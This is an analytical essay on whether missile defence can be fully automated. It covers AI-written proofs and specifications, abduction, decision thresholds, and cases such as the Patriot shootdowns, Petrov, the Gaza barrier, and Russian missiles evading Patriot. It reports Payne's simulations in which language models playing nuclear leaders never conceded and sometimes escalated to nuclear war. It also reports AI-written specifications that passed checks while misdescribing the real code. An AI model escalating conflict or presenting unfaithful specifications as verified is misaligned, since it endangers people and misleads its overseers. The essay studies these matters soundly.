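A missile shield would still need much more than this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantees hold within a model of one type of chip and operating system. They mostly rule out crashes, which is weaker than ensuring that the software does the right thing, and they cover single programs, not a network under enemy fire. Even so, it would be unwise to base a case against automatic defence on the claim that nobody can ever make such software reliable.

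AI now writes large programs quickly, too. Jarred Sumner used a pre-release Claude model to do much of the work of translating Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another (Bun, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, 2026). The original had about 535,000 lines, and the work took 11 days. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, puts the cost at $165,000.

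Both projects had an unusually clear target. The old version of Bun showed what the new one should do, and its developers already had a large set of tests. Claude also proved that a compression routine in the Linux kernel complies with its published standard, whereas developers of missile defence software would have no published standard for the enemy's missiles.

When proofs are easy to produce, the hard part is therefore the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a checked proof shows only that a theorem follows from a particular model and its assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but their examples support the point. Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how one database program keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned more or less the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but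 bore little relation to the program. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real code.

AI can find some violations of rules that nobody wrote down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of doing this and found that the simplest worked best. But a program's code and the way people use it provide evidence of its unwritten rules, whereas there may be no evidence of a manoeuvre that an enemy has never flown.

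### A correct program that misses

Suppose a defence has to meet this specification: for every object that follows a ballistic path, bring an interceptor within five metres of it. If B(x) means that object x follows a ballistic path and E(x) means that an interceptor gets that close, the theorem to prove is

for every x, B(x) → E(x)

Suppose Claude writes the program and the proof, and the checker accepts both. Ten seconds before impact, the software predicts where the missile will be and sends an interceptor there. The interceptor can shift its aim by up to 500 metres in the time left.

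This missile turns, accelerating sideways at 30 metres per second squared, about three times the pull of gravity, for the whole ten seconds. It ends up ½ × 30 × 10² = 1,500 metres from the predicted point, and the interceptor misses by about a kilometre. The program has no bug and the theorem is still true, because the theorem covers only objects for which B(x) is true, and B(x) is false for this missile. Russia's Iskander, for example, can manoeuvre in flight.

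The designers could broaden the specification to cover any missile that turns at up to 30 metres per second squared. The proof would then fail, because an interceptor with 500 metres of correction can keep up with a turn of only 10 metres per second squared. This failure is useful because the designers learn before a war that they need a more agile interceptor, and they have to write down a limit that might otherwise have stayed implicit in the code.

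The designers still have to choose the limit on how a missile can move. If they build for 30 and the enemy learns of it, the enemy has a reason to build for 40. With no limit, the specification would require hitting every missile however it moves, which no real interceptor could do. The theorem also needs a limit on the number of objects, because 50 interceptors can't engage 60 objects. Above the atmosphere, a light balloon coasts along the same path as a heavy warhead, so an enemy could exceed that limit with balloons.

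Parnas's essay on AI criticised programs built from experts' rules of thumb, which have little in common with systems trained on data. But a system trained only on missiles that coast is also unprepared for one that does not.

### Repair within hours

Fast rewriting is directly relevant to Parnas's claim that there would be no time for repairs. Suppose an enemy sends a new kind of drone at the same hour every night, and the defence misses it because of a software error. Engineers take three hours to find the error, and installing a correction everywhere takes another two. The drones get through on 22 nights if programmers need three weeks to write and check the correction, but on only one if AI does this in three hours.

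Parnas's objection can largely be met for raids like these, because people can diagnose the failure and approve new code between attacks while the defence remains fully automatic during each raid. An unlisted attack becomes a listed one after a single use, as long as the existing weapons can stop it. An enemy with ten unlisted attacks would still have ten successful nights. Parnas's objection still holds for a nuclear strike that is over in 30 minutes, because a repair that takes eight hours would come too late.

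Even between raids, releasing new code may take longer than writing it. Sumner's team merged the new version of Bun on 14 May 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began using it on 17 June, and Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, found the new code in his own copy. But Lockwood reported that on 27 July the rewrite still had no stable public release, and that the number of open changes proposed by Bun's automated contributor had nearly doubled in 18 days, to 2,475. An army under attack would accept more risk than a software company, but a bad update that reached every launcher at once would also do it more harm.

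Machine-checked proofs could reduce the risk that fixing one error introduces another. Analysts in the 1980s put that risk at between 5% and 50%, according to Adams. If the defence already has proofs for its listed attacks, engineers can install the corrected program only after a machine has checked that all those proofs still hold.

A fully automatic defence that tried to repair itself during a long attack would have a harder task, because it would have to write its own new specification. After a miss, the missile may have turned, the interceptor's steering may have failed, or the radar may have misplaced the target, and each calls for a different correction. Tolmach and Klaus cite an AI agent that produced formally valid versions of 89.5% of a set of graduate-level mathematical statements, but faithful ones only 60.5% of the time. In another study, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures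 in specifications that AI had written. With no person to review the result, the defence could prove its new program correct against a mistaken account of what had just happened.

Even if the diagnosis is correct, the new requirement may also conflict with an old guarantee. If interceptors wait longer before committing to an aiming point, they can follow a turning missile, but each launcher handles fewer missiles a minute and the proof about large salvos no longer holds. The software would have to decide during the attack which guarantee to give up.

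## The case for human judgement over automatic systems

Many military writers would have a person make choices such as which guarantee to give up during an attack. Some think no machine can make such choices, however much data it has. Others think machines can make forecasts but not set aims. Both groups usually conclude that people should supervise automatic systems, although supervisors have a mixed record.

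### Explaining a surprise

In *We’ll never have a model of an AI major-general*, Hunter and Bowen (2023) call predictions that AI will make or assist command decisions "dangerously wrong". Their argument depends on the distinction between deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning.

Deduction draws a conclusion that must be true if its premises are. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, gives the example of an analyst who knows that only supply trucks have three axles and travel in convoys. If the analyst sees a three-axle truck in a convoy, it must therefore be a supply truck.

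Induction generalises from past cases. If enemy vehicles have attacked every time they moved in a V formation, an analyst who sees another V will expect another attack. That expectation is reasonable, but the enemy may be bluffing this time.

Abduction is reasoning from a surprising fact to the explanation that would best account for it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, somebody sees Tim and Harry jogging together and concludes that they must be friends again. *A Peircean framework for explainable and human-centred artificial intelligence* explains that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought scientific inquiry began this way, with a hypothesis that researchers must then test. In Pfaff's battlefield example, armoured vehicles are too spread out for a defence and too irregularly placed for an attack. Soldiers suggest that the formation is a feint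 or is protecting something valuable, such as air defences. They then look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit one explanation or the other.

Hunter and Bowen's argument has four steps:

1. Commanders in war have to decide in situations that they do not fully understand and may never have met before.
2. Such decisions require abduction.
3. Machine learning relies on induction, because it draws its predictions from past examples.
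4. Induction cannot do the work of abduction, so more data and more computing power will not solve the problem.

The V formation shows the fourth step most clearly. Another thousand examples would improve the estimate of how often a V precedes an attack, but they would not explain a formation the enemy has never used before, because none of them contains that formation's cause.

Hunter and Bowen also criticise Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, for ignoring what they consider the biggest hurdle, undecidability. A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every instance of it correctly. They cite a proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering can encode any computation, so no program can work out who will win from every possible position, and war is no more orderly than a card game. But undecidability limits people as much as machines, and a defence with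 40 interceptors and ten minutes needs only a good answer to the one case it faces.

The third step is the weakest. Machine learning produces a system by induction, since training adjusts it to fit examples, but the trained system may still be able to reason in other ways. People also learn from experience, and this does not limit them to extrapolation. AI models now routinely debug programs by starting from an unexpected failure, proposing a cause and running the program again to check, which is abduction by the ordinary definition. They have also found new proofs in mathematics, which are hard to describe as predictions from past cases.

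Pfaff takes nearly the opposite view from Hunter and Bowen, and thinks AI is particularly valuable for supporting abduction. In his example, the software detects the odd formation, searches earlier reports for a precedent without a prompt, and updates its assessment as evidence arrives. But the example is invented, and in it the soldiers, not the software, think of the feint.

Some writers define abduction in a way that a machine could hardly satisfy. Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, by two Army War College teachers who agree with Hunter and Bowen, describes it as "deciding in the face of the unknown and unknowable". Nobody could test whether a machine or a general does that. Abduction in the ordinary sense can be tested by giving people and machines the same puzzling evidence and comparing their explanations.

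People do not necessarily explain surprises well either. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, points out that intelligence officers use deduction to study an enemy's doctrine and induction to study its recent operations. Both methods depend on the past, so both can miss unconventional action. His examples are Germany's fast-moving offensives from 1939 and Ukraine's fierce resistance in 2022. But the analysts who failed to foresee these events were human and capable of abduction.

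By 2026 it is therefore hard to defend the claim that machines cannot perform abduction at all. It is still plausible that they do it badly in war, and success at debugging is weak evidence that a model would see through a feint. A programmer finds out within seconds whether a hypothesis works, whereas a commander may never learn why the enemy moved, and the enemy may have planted evidence for the wrong explanation.

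### Prediction and judgement

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay make a more limited case for human judgement in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Data are what the decision-maker has observed. Prediction uses the data to fill in missing information, such as whether an approaching aircraft is hostile. Judgement determines how much each possible outcome matters, and action carries out the choice.

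For a decision to fire, the division looks like this. Let *q* be the probability that an approaching object is hostile, H the harm that shooting down a hostile object would prevent, and F the harm of shooting down a friendly one. Firing is better than waiting when

q × H > (1 − q) × F, or equivalently q > F / (F + H)

The sensors and software predict how likely it is that an object is hostile, but how bad each possible mistake would be is a judgement. If losing a friendly aircraft would be nine times as bad as letting one drone through, the defence should fire only when the probability that the object is hostile is above 90%. If the object may be a missile heading for a full barracks, and letting it through would be nine times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, the threshold falls to 10%. A better radar improves the estimate of the probability, but it can't measure how much a barracks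 matters compared with an aircrew.

Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that AI makes people more important in war. AI makes prediction easier, which makes the good data and clear judgement that prediction needs more valuable. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay compares this to a baker whose cheaper bread increases demand for butter and jam. He adds that AI has succeeded mainly in commerce, where data are plentiful, events repeat and companies obey the law, while war is comparatively rare, confusing and lawless.

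On this account, a task suits full automation if the data are good and people can state clearly what they want. Military defence meets these conditions in some respects but not in others.

| Task | Good data? | Clear aims? | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiming a close-in gun | Yes, radar keeps measuring the target | Yes | Machine |
| Matching interceptors to confirmed missiles | Usually, while the sensors survive | Yes, once people have ranked what to protect | Machine |
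| Telling warheads from decoys | Poor, because the enemy makes them look alike | Yes | Automation is premature |
| Choosing which city to leave less protected | Often good | No | People, using machine predictions |
| Deciding whether unexplained drone flights are an attack | Poor | No | People |

Decoys make an automatic system unreliable by giving it poor data, but an officer looking at the same radar returns cannot tell a balloon from a warhead either, and has less time to try. Those who argue for giving the task to people therefore have to show that people would use the poor data better or that they have other information.

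Whether the condition about data is met also depends on the war. Ukraine's nightly drone raids have started to resemble commerce in their repetitiveness, but a nuclear attack would not.

The people who own a defence can supply much of the judgement in advance. They can rank cities and bases, set the values of H and F, and leave the machine to apply them. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument therefore shows that people must set the aims, but not that they must be present during the attack. It counts against a fully automatic defence only when the aims change too quickly or depend on too many circumstances for anyone to write them down. For example, if 50,000 refugees arrived overnight in a town that had the lowest priority, a governor would notice at once, but the machine would keep protecting the empty factory next door unless somebody had linked its priorities to the number of people in each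 place.

### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies, points out in an essay for CSIS, a Washington think tank, that nuclear crises have supplied so little data that an AI would have to learn about them from simulations. Payne, whom Hunter and Bowen had criticised, has since simulated such crises to study how AI models behave in them. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one more against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

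On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions described in words, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. Occasionally an "accident" replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that suffered it knew.

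| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Games won with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war twice, both times because an accident pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. Gemini chose it deliberately once.

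The models reasoned about each other in some detail. One considered whether an opponent's mismatched signals meant deception or poor impulse control, and decided to assume deception. This is another example of abduction, in which the model chose between two explanations for a surprising fact. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts of its opponent's moves were off by an average of 85 points on Payne's scale, compared with 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini.

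Deadlines exposed the weakness of these forecasts. In one game, GPT-5.2 was restrained for 18 turns, then chose an expanded nuclear campaign on the 19th, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional mobilisation. In another game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's habit of making empty threats "may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike", but still forecast only a threat. Gemini had produced the right explanation, but its forecast followed the pattern of earlier turns. Hunter and Bowen would expect a machine to make this mistake, but would not expect it to produce the explanation.

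The models' choices are more troubling than the forecasts. Eight of the 30 actions involved some concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender. No model ever chose one of these, even when it was losing badly. The most conciliatory action they took was to return to the starting position, which they chose 45 times, or 6.9% of the time.

The game itself may explain part of this. It had a winner and a loser, so a model trying to win had little reason to concede, and one of the two leaders was written as a risk-taker. No people played the same games for comparison. Payne describes an earlier experiment that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and the models were significantly more aggressive. The three models in Payne's study are no longer the strongest, and newer ones may behave differently, but someone would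 have to show that they do.

A missile shield would have to judge whether an ambiguous launch is the start of an attack, which requires some idea of what the opponent is trying to do. Payne's results are a reason not to leave this judgement to models like those tested, although a missile shield does not choose between surrender and nuclear war. The results have little bearing on whether a computer should match interceptors to missiles.

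### People as supervisors

Most of these writers want machines to do the fast work while people supervise them. The Modern War Institute recommends the "centaur", a model popularised by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, in which a person directs the machine. It warns that under pressure centaurs tend to turn into "minotaurs", in which the machine directs the person.

Lack of time is one reason human supervision can fail. A supervisor who needs 15 seconds to understand a track cannot correct an engagement that lasts 10. Under Golden Dome's sliding scale of automation, humans will supervise less at the most dangerous moments.

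Supervisors also trust the display too much. CSIS reports that people defer more readily to a machine's judgement as a situation becomes more demanding, rushed and stressful, and a battle is all three. Pfaff wants systems to show their uncertainty, which should help if the software estimates that uncertainty accurately. If it gives a wrong label high confidence, the supervisor will see the same display as for a correct one.

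Relying on automatic systems can also erode human skill. Modern War Institute cites a Microsoft-funded survey of 319 office workers, in which people who used generative AI said they had shifted from solving problems to fitting its answers into their work. The survey relied on self-reports and did not cover air-defence crews. Still, an officer who has only ever approved a machine's plans has had little practice in making them, and will need that practice most when the machine fails.

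Supervision can do harm even if the supervisor is alert and skilled. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the machine is wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the supervisor corrects, and *w* the share of correct decisions that he wrongly overrules. If all errors cost the same, supervision reduces their number only when

e × c > (1 − e) × w

Suppose the machine is wrong in 2% of cases, and the supervisor corrects half of its errors but overrules 1% of its correct decisions. He adds about as many errors as he removes. If a better machine is wrong in only 0.2% of cases and the supervisor is as good as before, he raises the error rate from 0.2% to about 1.1%. The supervisor has to be more selective as the machine improves, and he also sees fewer errors to learn from. Supervision may still be worthwhile if the errors he catches, such as starting a war, are much more serious than the ones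 he adds.

Andrew Hill and Dustin Blair went further in War on the Rocks in 2025, arguing that advanced AI should shape command decisions even though its best recommendations may defy human understanding. Pfaff retells their example of Ulysses S. Grant, the Union general who left his supply lines behind in the Vicksburg campaign of the American Civil War. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman did not see what Grant saw, and neither man could calculate the chance of success. A supervisor who vetoed every plan he could not follow would have vetoed Grant's, along with many reckless plans that nobody remembers. Pfaff also allows that Grant may simply have gambled under political pressure. A commander therefore cannot learn from the example which incomprehensible plans to accept.

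### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. An American Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading for the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

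A British board of inquiry found several causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad. Much of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew lacked the wider picture that a headquarters could have given them. Their training had emphasised quick reactions and trust in the system. The board also concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had held their fire, because the aircraft was about to change course.

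On 2 April, a Patriot system reported a ballistic missile where there was only a US Navy F/A-18. According to Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, killing the pilot.

Human oversight did not protect the Tornado or the F/A-18. The crew in the Tornado case were "in the loop", meaning that a person approved the shot, but they had no independent information with which to challenge the system's misidentification. The F/A-18 was shot down because the crew supervising the system, who were "on the loop", did not understand what state it was in or realise what it would do next.

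The crews' trust in the display was also a statistical mistake. The US Defense Science Board, which reviewed Patriot's performance, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks in the areas Patriot was defending. If the software recognised every real missile and mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. Nearly a third of its alarms would be false, but a crew told only that the software was 99.99% accurate would expect almost all of them to be real.

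Two shootdowns cannot show that people working without automation would have done better. That comparison requires knowing how many friendly aircraft they would have hit over the same 41,000 flights, and how many of the nine missiles, all of which Patriot engaged, they would have missed. The Tornado case also cannot isolate the effect of automation, because working identification equipment or a proper link to headquarters might have saved the aircraft without any change to the software.

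### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. It rated the warning as highly reliable. Relations between the two countries were unusually tense because the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people aboard less than four weeks earlier.

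Petrov's job was to evaluate the warning and report to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He told them it was a false alarm. He had learned to expect a massive American first strike, so an attack with only five missiles made no sense to him. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it. Ground radars showed nothing, although they could not have detected any missiles until several minutes later. Investigators eventually blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellite's sensors had mistaken for the flames of rocket engines.

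Petrov reasoned by abduction. He had a surprising fact, five reported launches, and chose the explanation that made it least surprising. An example with invented numbers shows why the count mattered. Suppose that, before anyone counts the missiles, an alarm is equally likely to come from an attack or a fault. If 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with five missiles or fewer, and half of all faults would show that few, then an alarm showing five or fewer is 50 times as likely to come from a fault as from an attack.

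A programmer could write Petrov's reasoning into the software as a rule to wait for the radars whenever the satellites report fewer than ten launches. But somebody would first have to realise that the number of missiles was evidence about whether the satellite's warning was reliable. An enemy who learned of the rule could also begin with five missiles aimed at the radars. Petrov's advantage was that he knew about both the satellites and American strategy, so he could use the missile count for a purpose the system's designers had not planned.

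The Petrov case shows that a person can catch a false alarm that an automatic system rates as near certain, but not how often people do. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he had never been sure the alarm was false, and put the odds at about even. He also thought that colleagues with purely military training might have passed the warning on as genuine. Even if they had, Soviet leaders might not have launched, so nobody can say that his decision prevented a war.

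A false alarm at Petrov's post could have led to nuclear retaliation, whereas a missile shield that fires at a reflection will usually just waste an interceptor. The case for a human veto is therefore stronger for retaliation than for interception, except where an interceptor might hit an airliner or another country's rocket.

Sometimes the person is wrong. *A Quantum Probability Approach to Improving Human–AI Decision Making* lists the Patriot shootdowns alongside the case of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, as an attacker might, but the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that it was climbing.

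## Can enemy action be anticipated?

Choosing at random protects a defender only on the routes he knows about, and an example with numbers shows how much a missing route can cost. Suppose one air-defence battery can cover either route A or route B on any given night. It stops 90% of the missiles on the route it covers and 10% of those on the other. If the battery always covers A, the attacker will use B and lose only one missile in ten. If the commander tosses a coin every evening and keeps the result secret, the battery stops half the missiles on average:

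½ × 90% + ½ × 10% = 50%

The attacker cannot improve on this by switching routes, even if he knows about the coin.

Then the attacker finds route C, which is not on the commander's map and so is never covered. The battery stops only 10% of the missiles that come that way, so of ten fired each night, an average of nine get through instead of five. Once the commander learns about C, he can choose at random which of the three routes to cover, and the battery stops about 37% of the missiles on each (⅓ × 90% + ⅔ × 10%). The attacker gains four extra hits a night while the commander doesn't know about C, but little more than one a night afterwards.

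The commander may need some time to find out that something is wrong. Half of all nights were already bad because the coin fell the wrong way, so he can learn nothing from one more. Five bad nights in a row would happen by chance only one time in 32. A computer can do this sum as well as an officer, and it is probably better at choosing at random. But a run of bad nights is not enough to identify the cause, which might be a new route, a faulty radar or a spy who sees the coin.

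Adding routes to the list also weakens the defence. With one battery and *n* routes, the defender can guarantee only 10% + 80%/*n*, which is 26% for five routes and 18% for ten. A commander who covers eight imaginary routes as well as the two real ones cuts the guaranteed protection from 50% to 18% and gains nothing. Planners therefore have a good reason to leave out unlikely attacks, but the enemy sometimes uses one they left out.

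### The Gaza barrier

The 2014 war between Israel and Hamas exposed a network of tunnels from Gaza into Israel. In response, Israel built a barrier of concrete and sensors along the border, completed in December 2021. The Jerusalem Post, summarising an investigation by the Israeli news channel N12, put the budget at about 5 billion shekels, of which only 122 million, or 2.4%, paid for the fence above ground.

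The designers did expect people to try to climb that fence. In Globes' *Israel's defense undone by reliance on technology*, Yehoshua Kalisky of Israel's Institute for National Security Studies says the attack that the design had to withstand was based on the 2006 war in Lebanon, when Hezbollah fighters used a ladder to get over a high fence. He says nobody thought that attackers might fly across or break the fence down with heavy machinery.

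On 7 October 2023 Hamas fighters used drones that anyone can buy online to disable the machine guns mounted along the border and the cameras that fed the control rooms. Some attackers crossed by paraglider. Others opened the fence with explosives and bulldozers, and thousands followed on foot, on motorcycles and in trucks. Three observation balloons should have provided a second view of the border, but all had failed some weeks earlier and the army had put off repairing them until after the holidays. The attackers then reached the nearby bases and cut their communications, which made it hard to call for help. They killed more than a thousand people and took about 240 hostages. Israeli ground forces needed almost three days to regain control, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Guard down*.

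Elcano calls the guns "automated", but Globes describes them as remote-controlled, so soldiers watched a screen and decided when to fire. Little else at the border was automatic either. One officer told N12 that two robots patrolled the barrier only when journalists came. The attack therefore did not defeat an automatic defence, and it is only indirectly relevant to automation. The army had cut the number of units near Gaza and relied on cameras and other electronics instead, so it had little left to defend the border with when the cameras failed. A fully automatic defence that relied on the same cameras would have been equally unable to see the attackers.

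Israel also had a description of the attack. In 2018, military intelligence reportedly received a detailed Hamas plan for thousands of fighters to cross the border above ground. In the weeks before 7 October, Hamas practised on the fence with motorcycles, small bridges and explosives. A week before the attack, Hamas blew up a beam that helped support the fence, and N12 found no sign that the army responded.

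A former adviser on tunnel warfare, identified only as Langotsky, had proposed an exercise in which someone would play Hamas and work out how to breach the barrier. "I don't think that was done," he told N12. His account of this is second-hand, and many of N12's other witnesses were unnamed officers who had reasons to shift the blame. The Defense Ministry replied that it had built the fence to stop infiltration, not a mass breach with explosives, and that the sensors did give early warning.

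If the ministry is right, the fence roughly met its specification. One senior officer said it was only meant to delay attackers by 15 minutes. Such a fence is useful if troops can arrive in that time, but Hamas attacked on a Saturday morning during a holiday, when the army had crews for only 14 tanks in the area.

### Swerving missiles over Ukraine

The contest between Russian ballistic missiles and Patriot is much more directly relevant to automation. Patriot is the only system in Ukrainian service that can stop these missiles, chiefly the ground-launched Iskander-M and the air-launched Kinzhal. In *Ukraine's Air Force explains why Patriot systems have become less effective* (Tyshchenko, 2025), air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat says that Patriot engages ballistic missiles in automatic mode, and that a missile that weaves as it approaches makes it harder to calculate where the interceptor should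 meet it. He adds that missiles can also arrive from several directions at once, and a single battery's radar cannot detect them all.

A Financial Times investigation in October 2025 concluded that Russia had probably modified its missiles to fly a normal course and then dive steeply or swerve near the end. It reported that Ukraine stopped 37% of ballistic missiles in August but only 6% in September, although Russia fired fewer in September (Balachuk, 2025, *Russia modified its missiles to evade Ukrainian air defence*). This looks like a clear example of Parnas's premise that an enemy can change how his missiles behave at short notice.

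The two percentages make the evidence look clearer than it is. According to Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol IX*, Russia fired 188 cruise and ballistic missiles in September, about a fifth of them ballistic. That is fewer than 40 ballistic missiles, so a rate of six per cent means Ukraine shot down about two. A single good night could have multiplied the rate several times, and Ukraine had had such nights that summer, including one when it shot down 17 of 27 missiles.

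RUSI's *Iskander*, an analysis from a London defence think tank, warns against reading these averages as the odds for any one missile. From June to September 2025 Ukraine intercepted 67 of 179 missiles, or 37%, but 52 of the 67 interceptions came in just six engagements. In 36 of the 50 attacks it intercepted none. Ukraine often stopped either every missile in an attack or none at all. The battery in the route example would produce the same pattern, since it is either on the right route or somewhere else. The 37% average is consistent with a disastrous September, when Ukraine intercepted about two missiles, because the rate for June to August was about 45%.

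Andrzej Wilk and Piotr Żochowski of Warsaw's Centre for Eastern Studies raised a related objection in *Mutual attacks on border energy infrastructure. Day 1322 of the war* (2025). They point out that the 6% interception rate covers every ballistic missile the air force reported, including the many that Russia aimed at places with no Patriot nearby, where the chance of interception was close to zero. The rate therefore does not measure Patriot alone, and it could fall simply because Russia chose more undefended targets.

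Patriot also got worse. Ihnat confirmed this, and RUSI finds a downward trend since about 2024, even around Kyiv and Odesa, where Ukraine is known to have had launchers. RUSI considers two explanations plausible but unproven. Russian missiles may be following higher and steeper paths, which would bring them down faster, and doubling a missile's speed quadruples the sideways force it can use to turn. Russia may also have improved its decoys. RUSI doubts that large salvos overwhelmed the defence, because Ukraine seems, if anything, to have done better against those.

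Scarce ammunition also lowers the interception rate, because crews fire fewer interceptors at each missile. Missile Matters' *What Happened to Ukraine's Ballistic Missile Defense?* notes that Ukrainian crews used to fire two or three and probably now fire one. If a single interceptor hits 65% of the time, at least one of two independent shots hits 88% of the time. Going from two to one would therefore lower the rate by 23 percentage points even if the Russians had changed nothing. But the shortage had already begun by August, so it does not easily explain a sudden fall in September.

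Over the following year the rate recovered and fell again, more than once.

| Period | Ballistic missiles stopped | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 37% | Patriot updates and Russian changes both under way |
| September 2025 | 6% | Late dives and swerves, few launches |
| October 2025 | About 15% | More than three times as many launches |
| January 2026 | Nearly 40% | Possibly a delivery of new interceptors |
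| April 2026 | 17% | Interceptors scarce after the Iran war |
| July 2026 | 28% | Steeper final dives, interceptors still scarce |
| September to November 2026 | 8% | Empty launchers; includes hypersonic missiles |

The October figure comes from the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation that helps publish a monthly monitor of the air war. By its count, the recovery took about four months. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026) thought a delivery of interceptors might explain January's improvement, so it is unclear how much of it came from better software. Ukraine was sending data on each engagement to the Pentagon and the manufacturers, who used it to update Patriot, but officials told the Financial Times that the updates often lagged behind Russia's changes.

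Ukraine's interception rate averaged 37% over the first quarter of 2026, then dropped to 17% in April. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation attributed the drop to the war with Iran, which had used up interceptors. Russia also kept adapting. Welsch (2026) writes in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* that Ukraine had been stopping a remarkable number of missiles despite their manoeuvres, until Russia made their final dive considerably steeper.

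The latest figure comes from The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026), which reports 26 interceptions out of an estimated 331 launches since the start of September. An outside research group estimated the launches because the air force does not publish their number. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 11 Iskander-type missiles among that month's interceptions, but also omits how many Russia fired.

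Surprise probably explains little of this latest fall. Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026) estimated that the American stock of Patriot interceptors had fallen by at least 65% during the war with Iran. Sources told the Financial Times that the Pentagon was holding up about 60 interceptors meant for Ukraine and that some launchers were empty. Everyone expected the missiles, but neither perfect anticipation nor a better crew could have stopped them without interceptors to fire.

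The Iskander case is therefore better evidence that a planned response to an anticipated attack can go out of date than that an attack can go unanticipated. Patriot's response worked often enough in the summer of 2025, but within weeks it worked less well against nominally the same missile.

### Somersaults and a cardboard box

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built a detector to warn a squad of Marines when people approached. Its engineers spent six days training it on Marines walking around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot carrying the sensor and touch it without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two of them somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a fir tree in front of him. Paul Scharre tells this story in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and Task & Purpose retells it in *Marines outwitted an AI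 security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*.

The detector had been trained to recognise people walking, and nobody in its training data had somersaulted. Engineers call it distributional shift when a system's inputs differ from its training data. The designers could have fixed this particular gap in a day or two by filming Marines doing somersaults, but the detector could not flag the gap during the test because it had detected nothing.

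Scharre cautioned that the test did not show what AI could do in 2023, and it shows still less about 2026. General-purpose vision models now learn from enormous collections of images, and can describe a box with boots sticking out from under it without having seen that exact trick. A guard post can also combine cameras with heat sensors, or raise an alarm at anything that moves where nothing should, although deer will then cause false alarms. These improvements let a system detect many more tricks, but they do not guarantee that it will detect them all, and people have found ways to beat even Go programs that play far better than they do.

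The test also needed only eight people and one day. DARPA found a weakness that could have got a squad killed in a war, because it had told the Marines to look for one. Langotsky had wanted the same kind of exercise for a barrier that cost billions.

### Attacks that the defence expected

Failures like these are famous partly because successful defences attract less attention. On the morning the fence fell, Hamas also fired more than 2,500 rockets at Israel, and Iron Dome, the country's defence against short-range rockets, stopped 90% of them, according to Elcano. Iron Dome's radar tracks each rocket and its computer predicts where the rocket will land. It normally does not fire at rockets heading for open ground, so the 90% probably refers to those it tried to hit. Unguided rockets cannot swerve, and Israel had had more than a decade of practice against them. The part of the attack that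 Israel had prepared for mostly failed, while the fighters on the ground broke through. This comparison is unusually clean because the same attacker struck the same country on the same day.

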